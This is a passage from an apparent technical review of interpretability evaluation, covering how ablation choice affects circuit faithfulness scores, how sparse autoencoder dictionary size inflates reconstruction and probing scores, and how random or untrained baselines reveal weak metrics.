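Resampling can insert information as well as remove it. Miller and colleagues saw this with a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced activations throughout the model with their means, accuracy was about a third, the same as guessing. Resampling the activations instead brought accuracy down to 0 percent, because the substitute values came from an athlete in a different sport and encoded that sport.

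Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation is meant to measure. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions on the task, and replace a component's output with it. A constant can't carry information about the particular prompt, so any damage beyond this minimum from a zero, a mean or a randomly resampled value must come from spoofing. On IOI, for the median component, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeros.

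The choice of ablation also affects how the IOI circuit compares with others. Under the other ablations Li and Janson tried, an automatic search found circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85 percent less error than the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less error. They take this as support for optimal ablation, reasoning that the manual circuit came from careful study and so arguably contains the important parts.

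That argument is a little circular, since it assumes the manual circuit is good in order to choose the test that scores it well. Optimal ablation is also, by construction, the most lenient ablation that removes all information about the prompt. That leniency is reasonable for measuring deletion, but switching from means to optimal constants should lower the error of the same circuit, so readers need both figures to distinguish this drop from progress.

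### MIB and its two scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to standardise the test. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the substitute values, and it defines faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The 87 percent has no such baseline, which amounts to setting $m(\varnothing)$ to zero. The baseline matters. If a circuit scores 3.10 and the model 3.56, an empty circuit at 0 gives 87 percent, but an empty circuit at −3, because the counterfactual favours the other name, gives 93 percent.

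Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers were using faithfulness for two purposes, finding components that help performance and finding everything that affects it. They split it into two scores, both covering circuits that range from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If all of a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD would be 0.2, so it would score better than a perfect match on CPR but worse on CMD. CMD is the better choice for studying how a model works, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also recommends it for explaining the full algorithm.

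*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for finding components with a negative effect, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. The paper still reports CMD in an appendix, so readers can compare results.

Measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes also avoids having to choose an arbitrary faithfulness threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. The two models needed circuits of equal size to reach 85 percent faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit to get close to full faithfulness. A paper could therefore report a tie or a clear difference depending on the threshold it chose.

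The choice of ablation still matters under a standard test. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one fast search method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual values, so Mueller and colleagues expected methods that search with the same values to do best. The result doesn't show that optimal ablation finds worse mechanisms in general, and Mueller and colleagues used a version of it that needs less compute than Li and Janson's.

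### One score can cover several mechanisms

Recent work on variance suggests that part of the trouble comes from assuming each task has a single circuit. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, even when a person would say the task is the same. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Something similar may explain the gap between the two name orders in IOI. If so, no change to the ablation would remove that gap.

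Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a good score can hide such a mixture. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own task, but −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The mixed circuit therefore matched or beat the specialised ones, and readers could not tell from its score that it combined two mechanisms. The paper also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. Each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant in only 43 of those pairs.

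The search for a circuit adds more variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces this to importance scores that differ from prompt to prompt, even when researchers compute them exactly. When researchers average these scores over a limited dataset and keep only the top edges, small fluctuations can produce visibly different circuits. The paper leaves open whether those circuits share a stable core, because its measures treat all edges as equally important.

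### What to report with a circuit score

A paper should say whether its circuit consists of nodes or edges and at which token positions, and test the circuit at that level. It should name the ablation, the reference prompts and how many there are, and report the average logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. It should also say whether it averaged per-prompt ratios or took a ratio of averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does much of this in a few lines, with a formula that specifies mean ablation and a ratio of averages.

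The spread across prompts is more informative as raw gaps than as percentages, for the reason Wu and colleagues give, and a breakdown by template would show whether the average hides a weak group. Reports should leave scores above 100 percent uncapped, as *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) does. That paper reports such scores as overshoot, and it calls its result a "reconstruction circuit" because the circuit depends on the pair of runs that the test compares. Random circuits of the same size are also a useful control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

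The most direct way to show how much a faithfulness score depends on the ablation is to score the same circuit under more than one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for its sets of attention heads, with one test that removes them and two that patch in values from other runs. Finding a circuit can take months of manual work, but rescoring a finished one takes little work, and Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library supports zero, mean and resample ablation.

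## Very large dictionaries: better scores from more latents

A larger dictionary will usually reconstruct activations better, whether the added latents match concepts in the model or just give the autoencoder more directions to choose from. Unlike changing the ablation, enlarging the dictionary does produce a new explanation, which may be a better one.

### Why more latents fit better

Suppose activations had only two entries and lay evenly around a circle. No direction would mean more than any other, so a dictionary would have no concepts to find. Suppose also that an autoencoder reconstructed each activation using only the latent that points closest to it, so that L0 was always 1. Four evenly spaced latents would reach an explained variance of 0.82, eight would reach 0.95 and sixteen would reach 0.99.

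Real activations have far more entries and a good deal of structure, but extra latents help there for the same reason, on top of any real concepts they pick up. Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect on GPT-4. They used TopK autoencoders, so they could fix the number of active latents, $k$, and vary the dictionary size, $n$. In the notation of *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which studies how the pattern differs between layers, their formula is

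$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where $L$ is the share of the variation that the reconstruction misses, or one minus explained variance. For 64 active latents, the published coefficients give $A \approx 1.79$, $\alpha \approx 0.19$ and $B \approx 0.19$. Each doubling of the dictionary then removes about 12 percent of the error above the floor $B$. With 8 active latents a doubling removes only about 7 percent.

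Gao and colleagues warned that comparing errors at different dictionary sizes is "not a fair comparison", because a larger dictionary lets more information through, which makes a low error easier to reach. They also described the same limiting case as SAEBench, in which a dictionary with unlimited latents reconstructs activations perfectly with only one latent active at a time. Every possible direction would have its own latent, so the dictionary would have no structure.

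### What it costs to name a latent

L0 measures how many latents are active, but not how much information it takes to identify them. Identifying one latent takes 15 bits in a dictionary of $2^{15}$ latents (about 33,000) and 24 bits in a dictionary of $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million). With 64 active latents, the larger dictionary needs 576 more bits per token, even though L0 is 64 in both cases.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting these bits. They treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to a friend, who receives the dictionary once and a separate message for every activation. Each message has to name the active latents and give their strengths, so its length in bits is at most about

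$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is now the number of bits for one strength. The table combines the naming cost with the explained variance that Gao and colleagues' formula implies for GPT-4.

| Latents | Bits to name one | Bits to name 64 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{15}$ | 15 | 960 | 0.57 |
| $2^{18}$ | 18 | 1,152 | 0.65 |
| $2^{21}$ | 21 | 1,344 | 0.70 |
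| $2^{24}$ | 24 | 1,536 | 0.74 |

The extra bits probably don't explain much of the improvement. If each strength takes 7 bits, encoding a token with the largest dictionary in the table takes 1,984 bits. With that many bits, the smallest dictionary could use about 90 active latents, which by the formula would raise its explained variance only from 0.57 to 0.59. The larger dictionary would still be well ahead at equal message length. This estimate is rough because it relies on a fit at a single layer and an upper bound on the message length.

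It also leaves out the size of the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude this because it doesn't grow with the amount of text, which is reasonable when a computer is sending billions of activations. The size matters more to a person who wants to understand the model, because reading 16.8 million one-line descriptions at ten seconds each would take more than five years without a break.

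Their worked example uses GPT-2 small. An ordinary autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 entries of the activation directly needs 5,376. At the other extreme, they imagine a lookup table with one latent for every possible 128-token text, and they calculate that it needs 13,993 bits. Their formula actually gives 2,006, and they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The lookup table still needs more bits than the ordinary autoencoder, though the comparison is loose because the autoencoder reproduces only 93 percent of the variance and the table is exact. Nearly all of the 2,006 bits specify the 128 tokens, so the table's "explanation" of an activation is just the text that produced it.

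The only experiment in "Interpretability as Compression" is on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared their latents. In narrow dictionaries with a high L0, the latents were small fragments of digits. In wide ones with a low L0, they were nearly copies of whole digits from the dataset. The shortest messages came from a dictionary in between, whose latents were pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the near-copies. The same balance may not hold in a language model, but the digits make it easy to see what memorising latents look like.

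### Picking the best latent for each concept

Some scores measure whether a dictionary contains a latent for a known concept. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks on properties such as a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they trained a tiny probe on each latent separately and kept the best result. The score generally improved with dictionary size in their GPT-2 small autoencoders.

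A larger dictionary provides more latents to choose from, so the best one for each concept would tend to score higher even if none of the latents had anything to do with the concepts. Suppose a test has 100 examples, half of them positive, and each latent's predictions are random and independent of the others'. The best of $2^{15}$ such latents would typically classify about 70 examples correctly, and the best of $2^{24}$ about 76. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another. The same concern applies when they compare latents with the entries of the activation itself, as Gao and colleagues did, because an activation in GPT-2 small has only 768 entries.

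How much this matters in practice is unclear. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.), which picks latents by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples, found that probe scores stayed within a narrow range across dictionary sizes. If having more candidates gave a large advantage, it should have shown up there, although the main comparison only went up to about 65,000 latents.

Even with separate examples, a best-latent score tests very few of the latents in a large dictionary. The score on the 61 tasks depends on at most 61 latents, and it would be the same if the other 16.8 million were noise. It is a fair test of whether the dictionary has a latent for, say, French text, but a researcher who has no list of concepts can't use it to decide which latents to trust.

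### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to interpret, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent.

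Splitting can also improve the score without adding a useful distinction. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts that sometimes occur together. The autoencoder can learn one latent for each concept and activate both when both are present, or it can add a third latent for the combination and activate only that one. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 is always lower with the third latent.

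Message length, calculated here from how often each latent is active, distinguishes useful extra latents from wasteful ones. Suppose two concepts have one latent each, and a third latent replaces both when the concepts occur together. If each concept occurs on 10 percent of tokens, independently of the other, the third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the average message from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If the concepts are equally common but occur together on 9 percent of tokens, it lowers L0 to 0.11 and the message to 0.60 bits. A researcher who judges only by L0 and reconstruction would add the third latent in both cases.

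Narrower latents can also make readability scores less reliable. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an earlier automated test, although it also covers every other use of the word. Descriptions scored well on that test mostly by covering the latent's activity, and lost little for matching text where the latent was inactive. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and latents become more specific.

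### Absorption

Absorption is a worse kind of splitting, because the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent in an early layer appears to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" activates instead.

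This saves the autoencoder a latent. Every "short" starts with S, so representing the two facts separately would take two latents. By adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, the autoencoder can represent both with one latent and lose no accuracy. In Gemma Scope, the "short" latent points only slightly in that direction, but it compensates by being about five times as active on "short" as the main latent would be. Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this information. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent, and the effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" latent.

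They also reproduced absorption with four invented concepts whose true directions they knew. When the concepts were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of setting, so better training won't remove it as long as the objective rewards a low L0 and the concepts form a hierarchy.

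Absorption was more common in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope autoencoders. SAEBench found a similar pattern when comparing dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and the automated interpretability score generally rose with dictionary size, while absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The interpretability score can rise despite worse absorption because the judge is given passages where the latent is active and some random ones. If a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", it loses a point only if that word happens to appear in a random passage.

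Part of the trend in SAEBench may come from undertraining the larger dictionaries. All its autoencoders were trained on the same amount of text, but Gao and colleagues found that the amount needed for training to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times as large needs about five times as much text.

The measurement of absorption is also in some doubt. SAEBench replaced Chanin and colleagues' causal test with one based on directions alone. The blogger kubadvorak compared the two tests in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, using the property of whether a word starts with a capital letter. The newer test reported absorption in 12 percent of cases, against 3 percent for a random direction, while the causal test found none in 727 tokens. The comparison covers only one property, and the effect is small.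 Both tests show more absorption in wider dictionaries on the first-letter task, so the link between absorption and dictionary size doesn't depend on which test is right.

### Duplicates

Extra latents can also write the same thing into the model. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for this in more than 600 autoencoders, counting two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They also ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of total activity. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active latents overall.

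In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, from an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to the model's activations on a set of test prompts, the effect on the output was almost the same. Such pairs don't worsen reconstruction or L0, and they keep the number of unused latents down, so the usual scores don't reveal them.

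These results break redundancy down by dominance, not by dictionary size, so they don't show that larger dictionaries have more duplicates. Zhang and Wang do give a reason to expect this. Once a dictionary has more latents than there are concepts at the chosen level of detail, the extra latents must either go unused or share a concept with others. This argument is hard to apply because nobody knows the number of concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the dictionary size, and that even a regularly used latent need not correspond to a feature of the model.

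Even at a fixed size, a dictionary can reconstruct well and contain many duplicates. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a design called MP-SAE reached an explained variance of 0.96 on Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, compared with 0.90 for TopK. But MP-SAE had 874 duplicates, compared with 15 for TopK, and only 72 percent of MP-SAE's latents counted as usable.

### Dead latents

A dictionary's nominal size can be much larger than the number of latents it uses. Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues report that an Anthropic team trained a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Even if every live latent stood for a different concept, 34 million would overstate the number of concepts nearly threefold.

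The dictionary with the larger nominal size can have fewer live latents. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder, which scored 98.2 percent against zero ablation, had only 7 percent dead latents. That leaves about 15.6 million live ones, more than in the Anthropic dictionary with twice the nominal size. OpenAI's team kept the dead count low by initializing each latent's input weights in line with its direction and by training dead latents to reproduce the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of the latents died in their tests. A low dead count is an improvement only if the rescued latents aren't duplicates.

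The count of dead latents also depends on the cut-off. OpenAI's team followed Anthropic's definition, under which a latent is dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. A latent for a very rare topic could be counted as dead and still work correctly when the topic comes up.

*ELROND* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, found that increasing the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, with 32 active per input, raised the number in use only from 1,497 to 9,228. The share in use fell from 73 to 14 percent. The study settled on the smallest size. Its data covered only one concept, "monster", so many of the unused latents might have been useful on other images.

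### The case for large dictionaries

Nobody trains anything close to the limiting case. OpenAI's team trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 activations per latent, so it couldn't have stored them one by one. Covering every direction is also infeasible. If the activations have no structure, halving the typical distance to the nearest latent in a 768-dimensional space takes roughly $2^{768}$ times as many latents. A dictionary that improves noticeably when it doubles in size must be using regularities in the activations, though these could be frequent phrases as easily as concepts.

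The floor in the scaling formula implies that with 64 active latents, explained variance levels off at about 0.81 however large the dictionary gets. *The Geometric Wall* describes the floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0. An infinite dictionary could capture everything, so this can't be literally true, but it may well hold for any size that researchers can train in practice. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining variance could be unstructured noise, which latents reproduce very poorly.

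GPT-4 presumably represents a very large number of concepts, and a small dictionary can't include the rare ones. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better on all their quality measures, including the best-latent score. Their most convincing test replaced each latent in GPT-2 small with a simulation based on its explanation, a set of short token patterns, and then measured how well the model still predicted text. Larger and sparser autoencoders did better. Latents that are active for no describable reason can't improve the score on this test, so the score is much harder to inflate than explained variance. But a bigger dictionary uses more explanations, and a long enough list of token patterns would start to resemble a lookup table.

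### Recovery or memorisation

If a dictionary recovers concepts that the model has, the number of distinct latents in use should level off once it has found them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on a puzzle with a known number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the feature count stopped growing as the dictionary got larger, but with a weak penalty it kept growing at every size tested because the autoencoder was splitting single features into several. A plateau is therefore good evidence that the dictionary has found the model's concepts, but researchers could identify the right penalty only because they already knew the number of features. For a language model, they would have to show that the plateau holds across a range of penalties.

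Retraining is a more practical check. A concept that belongs to the model should turn up again when researchers train the dictionary from a different random start, whereas an arbitrary division of the activations is less likely to. In *Beyond SAEs*, a common measure of agreement between runs was 0.78 for TopK and 0.51 for MP-SAE, which had better reconstruction but many duplicates. Agreement doesn't prove that a concept belongs to the model, because two runs can share the same error. Absorption, for instance, follows from the training objective and would probably appear in both.

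Testing on new text is also useful, because memorising one passage doesn't help a dictionary reconstruct another. Comparing the dictionary with random ones of the same size shows how much of its score comes from having many directions. The strongest evidence would be that people predict the model's behaviour better with the larger dictionary than with the smaller one, given the same time to study each.

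### Disclosing the size

Along with the nominal dictionary size, a paper should report the number of live latents, the number of tokens used to decide which were dead, and the number of duplicates, with the similarity threshold. *Beyond SAEs* reports dead, duplicated and usable latents in the same table as reconstruction and agreement between runs, for three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, so readers can check whether a gain in one column comes with a loss in another.

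A paper that claims a larger dictionary is better should compare several sizes at the same L0 and report the amount of training text, message length in bits, and absorption rate for each. If it reports a best-latent score, it should also state how many latents were considered and whether the researchers chose the best one using the same examples they scored it on.

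## Random dictionaries and untrained models that score nearly as well

A random dictionary can reconstruct part of an activation, and some of its latents will match a concept by chance. Some of a trained autoencoder's reported score would therefore be there without any learning. Researchers estimate this amount by scoring a control in which they randomise all or part of the dictionary, or the language model itself.

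### Good reconstruction with few true directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with any latent's direction was above 0.8.

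The four designs tested were TopK, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, and JumpReLU learns an activity threshold for each latent. When all the true directions were equally common, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9 percent of them, perhaps because its fixed number of latents per activation leaves less room for other solutions.

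In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

The 7 to 9 percent figure is less bad than it sounds, because most of the directions were rare. The rarest occurred about three times in a million activations, while the most common 8 percent accounted for roughly 55 percent of all occurrences and the most common 43 percent for nearly 99 percent. The result with equally common directions is better evidence that explained variance can be high when the directions are wrong, because rarity can't explain it.

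Explained variance may still be useful for ranking designs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts. At a target L0 of 20, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance and on average similarity to the true directions. TopK was first on both (0.90 and 0.64) and Matryoshka was last (0.77 and 0.31).

### Three partly frozen autoencoders

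Nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but the cosine similarity with their starting values must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the thresholds and directions are free to change.

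They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test that swaps latent values between two entities, such as two cities. The score averages how often the intended attribute (such as the country) changes and how often the others stay the same.

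| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version had an automated interpretability score of 0.88, and the trained one had 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

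According to the abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The frozen decoder got the 0.69 and the soft-frozen decoder got the 0.73, but no single baseline achieved both. Picking the best baseline for each metric makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

Picking them this way makes sense because one handicapped autoencoder with a high score is enough to show that a high score on that metric doesn't prove an autoencoder has learned. Korznikov and colleagues state this conclusion and say it isn't a verdict against autoencoders. The same figures don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

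Across all three layers, the editing and probing results also differ by baseline. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric between trained and frozen autoencoders, covering two designs and two ways of drawing some of the random weights. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing on one latent and 20 for editing. It significantly beat the soft-frozen decoder in none of six comparisons on editing and two of six on probing, compared with 20 of 24 and 19 of 24 against the other baselines.

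So the claim of a match applies mostly to the soft-frozen decoder. Also, with only three seeds per autoencoder, a nonsignificant gap doesn't show that two autoencoders are equally good.

Some of the editing scores are close because an edit that does nothing can score close to 0.5. It never changes the intended attribute, but it leaves all the others alone. In Llama, one frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, the same as guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. Close scores like these reflect a problem with the metric, so they aren't evidence that random directions are useful for editing.

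### How much the frozen versions still learn

A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has turned by about 37 degrees. It is the sum of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which can be any that training produces. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

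Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary concept lies within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a close match, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still affect the model in the intended way.

They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular part can be at most 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. With directions completely frozen at the same kind of random start, it was 0.562. A small learned part therefore accounts for most of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over the frozen one.

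The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a control, because its encoder trains normally and can learn what each latent should respond to. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, so neither metric uses the directions that Korznikov and colleagues froze. The frozen decoder in the table also had directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, which gave it some information about the model. With directions drawn uniformly at random, its explained variance was 0.430 instead of 0.570.

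For his audit of SAEBench, Chanin made two control versions of a public Gemma autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. In the first, he shuffled the directions among the latents. In the second, he used a random encoder and decoder and tuned a threshold to give almost the same L0 as the original.

| Metric | Trained | Directions shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
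| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had little or no effect on probing or interpretability, which confirms that neither score tests the directions. The fully random autoencoder did clearly worse than the trained one on all three metrics and on the three others Chanin ran. Chanin summarises Korznikov and colleagues as showing that random-feature baselines match trained autoencoders, but his own random control did not match them.

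The random autoencoder still scores high on probing. Guessing gives 0.5, so the trained autoencoder is 0.358 above guessing and the random one is 0.244 above it. About two thirds of the trained autoencoder's margin did not depend on training the dictionary. It probably did depend on Gemma's training, because Gemma's activations already contain information about sentiment and topic that a random latent can pick up. The share could differ for another autoencoder, especially one with many more latents to choose from.

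### Trained dictionaries on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model but trained the autoencoders normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents.

They tried three kinds of untrained model. The first was Pythia before training. For the second, they replaced every weight in the trained model with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that a repeated word had a different vector each time.

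Heap and colleagues used fuzzing to score the descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves of the trained and randomised models overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised models' reconstruction was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower on readability than the trained ones.

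Untrained models probably score nearly as well because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can then have a latent for "river", and the description "active on the word river" is correct. The score fairly measures how well the description fits the latent, but it is misleading as evidence that the model has learned a concept.

The models did differ in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

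$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$, calculated over the passages where the latent is most active. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since the noise control had it too, so researchers have to read it next to a readability score.

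Loss recovered can't be compared in this way, because a random model predicts text very badly whether or not an autoencoder replaces its activations.

Heap and colleagues also cite results where training made a clear difference. In 2023, an Anthropic team found that automated interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more board structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' own result is therefore best read as showing that these metrics fail in some settings, especially large language models.

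### Image models: some metrics pass the test

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on autoencoders for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For CLIP, they used human-labelled images of birds and everyday scenes to compare trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations.

The existing MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to each other, hardly changed between the three conditions. Another existing metric, the Feature Monosemanticity Score, distinguished the conditions on images of everyday scenes but not on images of birds. A measure of whether images keep the same nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the monosemanticity scores were meant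 for single latents, and that they adapted them by averaging over a whole autoencoder.

Two new metrics did separate trained from untrained autoencoders. One finds the latents that best match each human label and measures the agreement. The other uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or striped belly, and checks whether the matched latents change accordingly. The second score was close to zero for both random conditions.

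Klotz and colleagues designed both of the metrics that passed, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the image-pair score has an advantage, because a random latent may match "striped" by coincidence in a set of photographs but is much less likely to change in the right direction when only the stripes change.

An untrained autoencoder's matching score also rose with dictionary size, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

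### The smallest difference one run can support

A trained autoencoder that beats a random one by 0.1 has probably learned something. Papers on new designs often claim much smaller gains, and for those the noise in the metric matters. If $s$ is the standard deviation of Chanin's five scores for one unchanged Gemma autoencoder, the smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders scored once each is

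$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.776 corresponds to a 95 percent test and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probe on five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
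| Probe on five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The table's value for this difference follows from Chanin's formula and his published standard deviation. By the same approach, averaging three runs of each autoencoder reduces the smallest reliable difference to about $2.3\,s$, and averaging five reduces it to about $1.5\,s$. Chanin gives 1.6 and 1.0, but these don't follow from his formula.

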